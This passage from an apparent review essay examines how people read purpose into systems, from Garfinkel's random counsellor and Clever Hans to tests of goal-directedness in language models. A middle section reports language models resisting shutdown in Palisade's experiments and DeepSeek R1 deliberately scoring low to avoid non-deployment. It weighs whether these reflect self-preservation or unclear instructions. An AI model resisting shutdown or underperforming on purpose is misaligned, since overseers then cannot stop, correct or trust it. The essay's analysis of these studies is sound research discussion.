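| Yes | Should we bring up our children in a neutral religion? | Should I study in the campus library? |
| No | Should we move away from our parents if they put pressure on us? | Can I develop good enough study habits? |
| No | Should we tell our children about our religious difference, or let them think there never was one? | Do you still believe I can get a physics degree? |

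The first student was told to stop dating the girl, and two questions later to carry on even if his father only pretended to approve. He had expected a no to the second of these questions, and decided that the counsellor probably didn't know enough about his father. His ninth question asked him to choose between two alternatives, so a yes or no couldn't answer it. When the answer was no, he took it to mean that they shouldn't hide the difference, and agreed because the children would find out anyway. Afterwards he called the advice helpful and said the counsellor had understood the situation, though not the personalities involved. He also said, "I heard what I wanted to hear in most of the situations".

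The physics student asked twice about his study habits and twice about his degree. Each time the second answer contradicted the first, and he didn't remark on it. After hearing that he couldn't develop good study habits, he asked whether, on that basis, the counsellor still thought he could get the degree. The answer was no, and the wording of his question made it look like a considered change of mind. The counsellor also told him to quit school, that he would get a commission in the Air Force, and that he would never get a degree of any kind. He had just explained that he would probably need a degree for the commission. He concluded that there was little point in working for a degree, and that he didn't need one for inventing, the work he wanted to do.

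### How the students made sense of the answers

Garfinkel used the experiment to demonstrate what the sociologist Karl Mannheim called the documentary method of interpretation. A person treats each event as evidence of an underlying pattern, then uses the supposed pattern to interpret the event. The students assumed from the start that the counsellor was giving them advice, so they interpreted each answer as part of that advice.

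Much of the advice came from the students' own questions. When the physics student asked whether he should come to school every evening to study, the counsellor answered only "no", and the student reported, "He says I shouldn't come to school and study." According to Garfinkel, this was very common, and all the students were surprised by how much they had contributed.

When an answer didn't fit, they waited for a later one to clear things up, reworded the question, or supposed that the counsellor had learned more in the meantime, had changed his mind or didn't know the details. These are reasonable responses to a real counsellor's inconsistency, but together they could be used with almost any sequence of answers, so hardly any sequence could count against the idea that the counsellor was giving advice.

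Some students suspected a trick. They were all reluctant to act on the suspicion, and it tended to fade if the answers made sense or agreed with what they already thought. Even they found it hard to grasp that the answers were random, and came to see them as part of a deception instead of as advice. They were right that somebody was deceiving them, but nobody had chosen the individual answers to do so.

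The experiment shows that people can find advice in random answers, but it gives little evidence of how readily they do so. All ten students reported advice, but that would happen about 3% of the time even if only 70% of such students would report it. Garfinkel gives few other counts, and calls the set-up a demonstration that exaggerated the method he wanted to study. He describes no comparison group whose questions a real counsellor answered. Such a group might have found the advice much more sensible, or noticed far fewer contradictions. The two transcripts offer a small accidental comparison, since the same nine answers seemed to fit two unrelated problems.

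These students had much more freedom as testers than most of the people in earlier experiments, since they chose every input and phrased it in ordinary language. The experimenter also knew the truth about the counsellor. But the students were asking him for help, not investigating him, and nobody asked them to consider whether he had any purpose.

### Viewers of moving shapes

In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), Heider and Simmel studied people who could only watch a film. It lasted about two and a half minutes and showed a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moving around a rectangle with a flap that opened like a door. Heider and Simmel had cut the three moving shapes out of cardboard and filmed them one small step at a time.

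Thirty-four undergraduate women watched the film and were asked to write down what happened. One described it almost entirely in geometrical terms, though she once called the large triangle "he". The other 33 (97%) described the shapes as living things, mostly people but birds in two cases. Nineteen told a connected story. In a typical one, a man is expecting a girl, who arrives with another man, and the two men fight.

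The experimenters told a second group of 36 women to interpret the movements as people's actions. All but one described the large triangle as aggressive or something similar, and 33 said the disc went into the "house" to escape the fight or find protection. Half said the triangles were two men fighting over a woman.

A third group of 44 saw the film backwards, and all but two described human actions. Their stories varied much more. In one, a prisoner escapes from people who have come to kill him, and in another, two parents argue over a child. The questions these women answered, such as "What kind of a person is the big triangle?", referred to the shapes as people, as did the second group's instructions. So only the first group's descriptions show how readily viewers describe shapes as people without prompting. The other two groups' answers show that the movements influenced which story people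 told.

People can also tell a story about shapes without believing that the shapes want anything. One woman in the first group wrote a mock melodrama about a villain, a hero and a "sweet circle", and joked in it that she had not caught the exact conversation. Heider and Simmel did not ask whether anyone thought the shapes had aims. They used words such as "fight" and "chase" in their own summary of the film because a purely geometrical description would have been too complicated. Many of the women may have used such words for the same reason.

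The viewers were also responding to real coordination between the shapes' movements. The shapes had no goals, but the people who moved them made one repeatedly follow or strike another. According to *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes*, many later researchers have kept using the original film, so much of the evidence in this field depends on the same few minutes of movement.

### Marbles that people could or couldn't control

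*The role of control in attributing intentional agency to inanimate objects* (Barrett and Johnson, 2003) compared people who controlled an electromagnet that moved some marbles with people who did not control it. All the participants then described the marbles, and the researchers looked for language that gave the marbles human qualities. According to Waytz's review chapter *Making Meaning by Seeing Human* (2013), people who controlled the magnet rarely attributed intentions to the marbles, while the others did so significantly more often.

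The psychologist Adam Waytz attributes this to the need to predict. People who move a marble themselves can predict where it will go, so they don't need to suppose that it wants anything. But they also know for certain what is moving it, and that knowledge alone might have had the same effect. Adding a group that watched somebody else work the magnet in plain view would help separate the two explanations. The experiment also compared having control with not having it, so it doesn't show what happens when people have control and then lose it.

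Garfinkel's students also chose their inputs, but they still saw a purpose that wasn't there. The difference may be that the magnet moved the marbles, whereas the students' questions had no effect on the answers. Choosing inputs helps only if the tester can find out whether the outputs depend on those inputs. The students couldn't easily tell, because a yes or a no almost always makes sense as a reply to a yes-or-no question.

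### Devices that behave unpredictably

Unpredictable behaviour seems to encourage people to see a mind. Waytz describes several studies of this that he and his colleagues published in 2010. In the first, the more often people reported that their computers malfunctioned, the more they reported thinking of the computers as having minds. This is only a correlation, and the causation might run the other way, since someone who thinks of a computer as stubborn may remember its failures better.

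Three experiments avoided this problem by comparing gadgets or robots that worked predictably with others that didn't. In all three, people attributed more mental states to the unpredictable ones. The researchers also found more activity in brain regions associated with thinking about minds. In at least one experiment, according to *The Consequences of Anthropomorphic and Teleological Beliefs in a Global Pandemic*, people judged the gadgets from descriptions. They therefore could not test whether the unpredictable behaviour had a simple cause.

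In another of the 2010 studies, people watched videos of a robot, and some of them were paid to predict what it would do. The paid group attributed more human characteristics to the robot than the unpaid group did. If the result holds more widely, asking testers to predict what a black box will do may itself make them more likely to see a mind in it.

Bad outcomes can have a similar effect. In a 2009 study by Morewedge, people played games for money with an unknown partner. They were more likely to conclude that the partner was an intentional agent rather than a mindless computer when they lost money or received an unfair share. Someone losing to Shannon's mind-reading machine, which had only 16 bits of memory, might therefore overestimate its cunning.

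Waytz's chapter gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so they may be small. They also depend on how the researchers measured belief in a mind. Koban and Banks, who reanalysed six studies of a humanoid robot with 967 participants in all, distinguish rating a robot's mental capacities from stating outright that it has a mind. *Disambiguating Anthropomorphism and Anthropomimesis in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) cites a review that found seven definitions of anthropomorphism in 57 studies. A higher rating for an unpredictable gadget is therefore weak evidence that anyone believed it had a purpose.

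### What the person adds

In all of these experiments, people added something to what they saw. Garfinkel's students added the most, because they supplied the questions, the background and the explanations for answers that didn't fit. Heider and Simmel's viewers asked no questions but drew on their knowledge of fights and jealous lovers. People watching the rubber-band film similarly saw a drawing in movements meant only to keep a knot still.

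A chatbot's reply contains far more information than a yes or no, so its user has less to fill in. But users still supply the background. Like Garfinkel's students, some users of the chatbot Day mistook a fixed pattern for a response to them.

Once people have assumed a purpose, behaviour can look more orderly to them. Waytz cites research in which describing the stock market as if it were a person made people feel its trends were more likely to continue. In another study, from 2010, people wrote about animated shapes, a puppy, a moving alarm clock and a robot, treating two of the four as if they were human and describing the other two objectively. They felt that they understood the first two better and could better predict what they would do. Whether they really could is an open question, so a tester's growing sense of understanding a system is poor evidence that the tester has found its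 purpose.

### Why seeing purpose is often reasonable

Seeing purpose in people and animals usually works well. Waytz points out that knowing what someone wants helps predict what they will do, and that people can use what they know about themselves to understand less familiar things. *The roles of cognitive dissonance and normative reasoning in attributions of minds* adds that treating things as if they had minds can improve attention and memory for events.

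Garfinkel's students also had good reason to trust the counsellor, because the experimenters had promised that he would answer as well as he could. Suppose the physics student had put the chance that the answers were random at 1%. Suppose also that a sincere counsellor would reverse an earlier answer 10% of the time, while random answers would do so half the time. After two reversals, the probability that the answers were random becomes

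(0.01 × 0.5²) / (0.01 × 0.5² + 0.99 × 0.1²) ≈ 0.20.

The student should have become much more suspicious than he was at the start, but he would still have been right to think the counsellor was probably sincere. His mistake was to ignore the contradictions altogether. Repeating a few more questions would have given him much stronger evidence.

These experiments also can't show how often people are wrong in everyday life, because the purpose was absent every time. Let b be the share of everyday cases in which there really is a purpose, h the chance that someone sees a purpose when there is one, and f the chance that they see one when there isn't. The share of reported purposes that are false is then

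f(1 − b) / (f(1 − b) + hb).

Suppose people report a purpose in every case that has one and in 97% of cases that don't. The 97% comes from taking the first group's descriptions of Heider and Simmel's film at face value. If 95% of everyday cases involve a purpose, only about 5% of the purposes people report are false. If half do, about 49% are false. A habit of seeing purpose that is reliable with people can therefore be unreliable with machines.

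Nobody has good figures for the other side of this calculation either. Some studies suggest that people judge intentions accurately, but Willett and colleagues object that these studies didn't test whether people could tell intentional from unintentional behaviour. Participants judged either actors pretending to have an intention or animations that researchers had programmed to look intentional. The formula also covers only whether a purpose exists, and a tester can be right about that but name the wrong purpose.

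## Tests that show an apparent purpose to be an illusion

Repeating a few questions would probably have exposed Garfinkel's random adviser, but most illusions of purpose take more planning to expose. Purpose here means the goal a system actually pursues. An apparent purpose is an illusion if the system's behaviour isn't organised to achieve the goal the tester named, even if the system is pursuing a different one. To expose the illusion, a tester needs a situation in which the supposed purpose and another explanation predict different behaviour.

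### Keep the answer from the questioner

In 1904, a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans seemed able to read, count and do arithmetic. He answered questions by tapping a hoof, and the questioner rewarded correct answers with bread or carrots. His owner, Mr von Osten, believed Hans was working out the answers.

In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes testing a horse on questions whose answers the questioner knew and on others whose answers the questioner didn't know. A horse that was really calculating should do equally well on both.

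| Task | Correct when the questioner knew | Correct when the questioner didn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number on a card | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a word in a row of placards | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Counting balls on a frame | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

For the sums, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans could know the total. Pfungst alternated the two kinds of question so that nobody could blame the failures on a tired or confused horse.

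Pfungst then fitted Hans with large blinders. Hans answered 89% of 56 questions correctly when he could see the questioner, and only two of 35 when he couldn't. Eventually Pfungst spotted the cue. After asking a question, people bent forward slightly, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they jerked their heads up a little without meaning to, and he stopped. People who watched Pfungst question the horse without knowing about these movements never noticed them.

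The test showed that Hans was not trying to solve the problems, and it led Pfungst to a better explanation, that Hans had learned which movements to watch for to get food. Hans is an early example of a system that learned from its testers. They chose his inputs, though nobody knew the right explanation in advance.

Incomplete blinding can mislead. With an earlier, smaller pair of blinders, Pfungst couldn't tell in 39 of 108 tests whether Hans had managed to peek, and Hans answered 72% of those correctly. Von Osten counted such cases as tests without sight. Adding them to the 25 tests in which Hans certainly couldn't see raises his success rate from 24% to about 53%, which would suggest that he didn't need to see anyone.

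Von Osten also had a theory that Hans could hear questions people spoke only in their heads. He tested it by blocking the supposed sound, for instance with ear-muffs. Hans got 19 of 20 questions wrong when the sound was supposedly blocked and all 28 right when it wasn't. When Pfungst repeated the tests, Hans answered some questions correctly under both conditions. A tester who knows what ought to happen can get almost perfect support for a false theory. Someone who suspects a chatbot of promoting a manufacturer might likewise word questions in ways that invite the brand's name. They could guard against this by having someone unaware of the suspicion write the questions.

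### Block the usual route

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), the American psychologist William James contrasted Romeo with iron filings. Filings fly towards a magnet, but if a card covers the magnet, they press against the card and stay there. If a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he climbs it or finds another way round. The filings follow a fixed path and reach the magnet only if nothing is in the way, whereas Romeo changes his path to reach a fixed end.

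A tester can apply this idea by blocking the system's usual route and watching whether it finds another. If the system keeps doing what no longer works, that counts against the supposed purpose. The test for the controlled variable is based on the same idea.

The best-known example of such a failure is a digger wasp called Sphex. The wasp brings a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance, goes inside as if to inspect the nest, then comes out and drags the cricket in. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and goes in again alone. In the usual telling, she repeats this however often the cricket is moved, as many as 40 times, which shows that her apparent foresight is only a fixed routine.

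Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced this version to a 1963 book by the engineer Dean Wooldridge, which Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made famous. The French naturalist Henri Fabre had reported the 40 repetitions in 1879, but in another colony of the same species, he saw the wasps drag the cricket straight in after a few attempts. Wooldridge's probable source also mentioned American researchers whose wasp had done the same, but Wooldridge left this out.

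Later results were just as mixed. In 1985, Jane Brockmann reported testing 31 wasps by moving the prey to 15 different places in turn. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all 15 times, ten broke out of the loop, five gave up looking for the prey, and four didn't finish for other reasons.

Even the wasps that never broke out of the loop pose a problem for the usual interpretation, because they fetched the cricket every time it moved, so their behaviour was still organised to get it back to the burrow. They failed only to skip a step that an onlooker thought unnecessary, and that step may have been useful. Some related wasps turn round inside the nest, and Brockmann thought that repeated visits helped to stop prey from getting stuck. To block a goal, a tester has to know which steps the system needs to reach it.

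Failure may also reflect a lack of ability. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that an agent that consistently fails at a task may still have the goal. A man who can't climb may want to reach Juliet as much as Romeo does. So the tester needs to check separately that the system can get round a similar obstacle. Success can also mislead if the system met the same obstacle in training and learned a fixed response to it.

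### Swap the outputs

An experimenter could adapt Garfinkel's random answers to check whether testers would report a purpose whatever the system did. In some sessions, the experimenter secretly replaces the system's outputs with random ones, or with outputs recorded from another tester's session. Each tester then says whether the system has a purpose and, if so, what it is. If testers report the same purpose just as often in the altered sessions as in the real ones, their reports provide no evidence that the system has that purpose.

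Suppose 70% of people who test a real chatbot say that it wants to sell them something, and 65% say so when the outputs are swapped. One such report is then only about 1.08 times (0.70/0.65) as likely with the real chatbot as with swapped outputs, so it should barely change anyone's opinion. If only 10% said so with swapped outputs, the report would be seven times as likely with the real chatbot.

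No known study has made this comparison with a trained system and asked people to name its purpose. Geng and colleagues used a yoked control, but their testers were language models looking for rules.

Random outputs remove any pattern, while a replay keeps the pattern and removes only its connection with the tester's inputs. Suppose a chatbot recommends one manufacturer no matter what people ask. People who read a replay could correctly identify the chatbot's purpose as often as people who talked to it. This tie would show that people could find the purpose without choosing any inputs, not that the purpose was an illusion.

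People must also not notice the swap. That was easy with Garfinkel's yes-or-no answers, but a chatbot's reply to someone else may be about the wrong subject. People might then stop seeing a purpose simply because the conversation makes no sense. A system that chooses songs or makes moves in a simple game would be easier to test this way.

### Return to the same point

A chatbot playing twenty questions may say it has thought of an object. It answers each question, and when the player gives up, it names an object that fits every answer, so it seems to have had that object in mind all along.

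Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, explain how to check whether a chatbot has chosen an object in a game of twenty questions. After the chatbot names its object, the player regenerates that reply from the same point in the conversation. The chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits all its answers equally well, which couldn't happen if it had settled on one at the start. A language model repeatedly produces a likely continuation of the text so far, and that text doesn't identify the object. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026) turns this case into a web game for students, in which the same history of questions can lead to different objects.

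In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), researchers told a model to choose secretly from ten numbered options. Every run had the same transcript up to that point, which left the model in the same state, so no run could contain its own secret choice. When the model later named a choice, its answers were spread across all ten options. When the researchers wrote in the model's context that its secret choice was option 8, the model gave that option about 99.9% of the probability.

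The model's explanations were equally misleading. Its reasons matched whichever option it had just named. A tester who asked why it had made its secret choice could therefore get a plausible reason for a choice it had never made.

Newer models may not fail this way. Shanahan and colleagues point out that a chatbot could write the object in a hidden note, and *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026) argues that language agents need a private working memory for such games. A chatbot that reasons privately before replying could record its choice in that reasoning, as long as it can still access the reasoning in later replies. The test result then depends on both the model and what the software saves between replies.

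Shanahan and colleagues argue that a language model doesn't commit to one character but can continue a conversation as any of the many characters that fit what has been said so far. A threat or a declaration of love may therefore be only one possible continuation. Their argument mainly concerns models that haven't yet had the further training that turns them into commercial chatbots. That training can produce stable tendencies, as the planted behaviours in AuditBench show. A tester who thinks a reply reveals a purpose should regenerate it several times and check whether the same purpose appears, even in different words.

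Getting the same answer a few times may not show that it was chosen in advance. Suppose a model outputs "piano" 80% of the time and "violin" the rest. Two replies will match 68% of the time, and ten will all match about 11% of the time. Software that always picks the most likely next word may produce "piano" every time, even if it was never chosen in advance. Varied answers are therefore good evidence against an earlier choice, stronger than the evidence identical answers provide for one.

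### Remove a rival explanation

In 2025, Palisade Research, an AI safety group, reported that some language models interfered with attempts to shut them down. The models were solving a series of maths problems when they learned that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. Some people saw this as evidence that the models were trying to preserve themselves. Others thought the instructions were unclear, since the models had also been told to finish the problems.

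*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) summarises Palisade's findings on 13 models. The three most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. When the user's message told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 2% of the time when its instructions gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

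Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports a similar experiment on the company's own model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Different explanations of the resistance predict different results when the instructions or the timing change:

| Explanation | Task unfinished, priority unclear | Told that shutdown has priority | Shutdown comes after the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model strongly values its survival | resists | resists | resists |
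| The model protects its task unless told otherwise | resists | complies | complies |
| The model doesn't know which instruction has priority | often resists | complies | complies |
| **Gemini's actual rate of immediate compliance** | **7%** | **100%** | **100%** |

The researchers ran each version 1,000 times. Gemini still complied every time when they told it that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs of each version that had clearer instructions or a later shutdown.

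These results count strongly against a powerful drive to survive. They don't rule out a weak one, as Google DeepMind accepts, because a model may have a drive to continue that is weaker than its tendency to follow clear instructions. Zero failures in 1,000 runs is also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%. Some models may not have treated the threat as real. In a third of the original runs in which Gemini did not comply at once, its reasoning mentioned that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle.

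The experiment also can't separate the last two explanations in the table. In the comments on the post, a critic argued that a model that resists shutdown because it would stop the model from finishing its task is already showing the worrying behaviour, even if a clear instruction can override it. A defender of the post replied that reasoning about one task is different from a general tendency to seek survival, and that the experiment gives no additional evidence for the latter. They were partly arguing about what "self-preservation" means. Self-preservation as a means of finishing the maths could still explain the original behaviour, but the experiment gives little support for self-preservation as an end in itself.

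Thorstad's main objection is that the evidence is narrow. Palisade studied one task, in which resisting did no significant harm, and Grok 4 accounted for most of the resistance that remained after the instructions changed. Thorstad therefore accepts that some models resist shutdown in some situations, but does not accept that this alone makes resistance likely in a catastrophe.

Removing a rival explanation can mislead if the tester changes something else at the same time. In *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, Gerson and Aditya studied models that had read they would not be deployed if they scored above 50% on an arithmetic test. DeepSeek's R1 model scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs, although it could get nearly everything right. Its reasoning suggested it thought the user wanted a low score. Two rewrites of the instructions cut the rate to 6.5% and 4.2%,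 and Gerson and Aditya concluded that confusion explained the behaviour.

However, one version labelled the passage about deployment as something for models to ignore. The other moved it to the bottom of a longer file, with a note saying it had been removed so models wouldn't see it. Either change might have worked by making the consequences less noticeable rather than by making the user's wishes clearer. *Why did my model do that?*, a companion post, calls changing the prompt the most effective way to check an explanation, but warns that it can be hard to know what a change to the prompt has changed. It recommends combining several methods that are unlikely to fail for the same reason.

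### Comparing purposes with simpler rules

Each of these tests checks whether a purpose predicts behaviour better than some alternative, and a tester can quantify the comparison. Suppose a small robot seems to head for its charger but may only be following a fixed route. At each step it can move in four directions. Under each explanation, the predicted move has a probability of 0.9 and each of the other three moves has a probability of 1/30.

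The tester starts the robot somewhere new and watches ten moves. The two explanations predict the same move six times. On the other four, the robot does what "go to the charger" predicts three times and what "follow the route" predicts once. Each of these four moves favours one explanation by 0.9 ÷ 1/30, or 27 to 1. The move that favours the route cancels out one of the three that favour the charger, which leaves odds of 27², or 729 to 1, in favour of the charger.

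Next, the tester moves the charger. The robot makes three moves towards the window beside the charger's old position. Both explanations fail equally on all three moves, so the odds between them stay at 729 to 1, and a tester who considered only these two would still be almost certain of a wrong explanation. A third explanation, "go to the window", predicted the same moves as "go to the charger" before the change and predicts all three correctly afterwards, so the odds favour it over "go to the charger" by 27³, or 19,683, to 1.

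Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned such comparisons into a general method. They describe a device by how it reacts to its surroundings, and an agent by what it is trying to achieve. If both descriptions are equally plausible beforehand, the probability that a system is an agent is

P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D),

where A is the average probability that a set of agent models gives to the behaviour, and D is the same average for a set of device models.

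They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. In the device models, each move depended on the previous move and what was directly ahead. In the agent models, the triangle headed for a balloon but sometimes made mistakes. The scores in the table are negative natural logarithms, and a lower score means a better prediction.

| Path | Device score | Agent score |
|---|---|---|
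| Running in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Following the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Taking a roundabout route to a balloon | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The difference of about 6.85 for the straight path means that the agent models gave that behaviour roughly 940 times the probability that the device models did. The roundabout route was still evidence for an agent, although it took 66 steps instead of 36. The simple rule "turn when there is a wall ahead" predicted wall-following far better than any of the four goals did, even though the behaviour might look like a wish to avoid walls.

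The random path shows a weakness of the method, which can strongly favor one set of models even when both predict poorly. The comparison gave a 92% probability that the system was a device. But guessing each of the four moves with equal probability would score 100 × ln 4, or about 138.6, which is better than either set of models.

The same path can also count as evidence for or against an agent, depending on whether the tester includes agents that can change their goal. When the triangle set off for one balloon and then went to another, the device models scored 64.5, agents with a fixed goal scored 92.1, and agents that could change their goal scored 30.3.

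MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, avoid part of this problem by comparing a goal with pure chance. In their simplest example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. They consider mice that pursue the cheese with every degree of reliability and pick the one that best predicts the real mouse. Its score is

average of [ln p(move) − ln(1/2)],

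where p(move) is the probability that the model gives to what the mouse does. For a mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time, this is

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + ln 2 ≈ 0.19.

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores zero. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour depends on the cheese just as much.

MacDermott and colleagues trained agents to reach goals of different sizes in a grid with a cliff. The score for the intended goal fell as the goal grew, even though the agents played optimally. Many kinds of behaviour reach a large goal, so reaching it is weaker evidence that an agent was trying to.

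If an agent can reach its goal only through some intermediate state, it may score at least as high for that state as for the goal itself, so a high score doesn't show whether something is a means or an end. The score also doesn't show what would happen in new conditions. The CoinRun agent could have scored highly for "get the coin" on its training levels, and only moving the coin would have lowered the score. MacDermott and colleagues also point out that any fixed pattern of actions gets the maximum score for the goal of performing exactly those actions. Measuring how strongly a language model aims to produce the text it produces would therefore reveal very little.

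Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude from problems like these that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and each of these goals could be specified in ever more detail. A mouse competing with another may move away from the cheese as a bluff. On their view, a goal-directedness score describes how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system alone.

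Their objection is right about the score, which depends on the goals and actions the tester chooses to compare. It is weaker against a specific prediction. Once a tester has claimed that the mouse wants any cheese, it counts against the claim if the mouse is hungry and ignores a new piece it can reach.

### The thermostat and the blue-minimizing robot

Explaining a system's mechanism doesn't show that its apparent purpose is an illusion. A thermostat's sensor only closes a switch when the room is too cold. This mechanism explains how the thermostat keeps the room near the chosen temperature, even when someone opens a window and the heating has to stay on for longer. According to Orseau and colleagues, describing a thermostat by its mechanism is about as simple as describing it by its purpose, so neither description has a clear advantage. For a program that plays the board game Go, the description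 by purpose is much shorter, because "it wants to win" replaces a vast list of numbers.

The writer Scott Alexander described a harder case in a 2011 essay, *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*. A robot moves around, scans its surroundings with a camera and fires a laser at anything that looks blue enough. Someone who watched it destroy blue objects would conclude that its purpose was to reduce the amount of blue in the world. If a projector creates a blue hologram in front of it, the robot fires at the hologram, which the laser can't damage, and never at the projector. If someone puts a colour-changing lens over the camera, the robot leaves blue objects alone and makes no attempt to remove the lens.

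These results refute the purpose "reduce the amount of blue in the world", at least if the robot can do better. They don't refute "destroy whatever looks blue", and a tester can revise that too if it fails the next test. The tester could keep revising the supposed purpose until it is to do exactly what the program does. No test can refute that version, but it is useless for prediction, like the reward that Armstrong and Mindermann gave to an agent for following its own policy. A narrower purpose is worth proposing only if it predicts something that a simple rule about the robot's reactions doesn't.

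Dennett's approach would treat this as a question about which description predicts best. Calling the robot a blue-minimizer predicts its behaviour well on an ordinary day but badly near a projector, where a description of its camera and laser predicts better. For Dennett, such patterns are real and an observer can be wrong about them, but there is no further fact about what the robot "really" wants. Dennett also argued that a simple thermostat has so little connection with the world that it could just as well be regulating the water in a tank if it were wired to different equipment. More senses and more ways of acting would narrow down what its states could be about. Similarly, there would be a stronger case for calling the robot a blue-minimizer if it could recognise projectors and switch them off.

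A realist about goals, such as the philosopher Jerry Fodor, would say that a system has a goal only if some internal state represents the result and helps to cause the behaviour. The robot's program contains a threshold for blue in the camera image, but nothing that represents the amount of blue in the world. On this view, the description "minimize blue" was false from the start, and would have been even if it had predicted every shot for years.

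Dennett and a realist can agree that the hologram exposes a mistake, but they disagree about a system that passes every test. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up each reply in an enormous table. If such a table covered every situation the robot could meet, its outputs would match those of a robot that really represented blue objects and planned how to destroy them. Dennett's approach gives a tester good reason to credit both with the same purpose, while a realist would want to examine their internal workings first. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* does part of what the realist wants by studying an agent's internal representations alongside its behaviour. But Rajcic and Søgaard point out that this requires assumptions about what the internal states mean, so examining them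 doesn't remove the need for interpretation.
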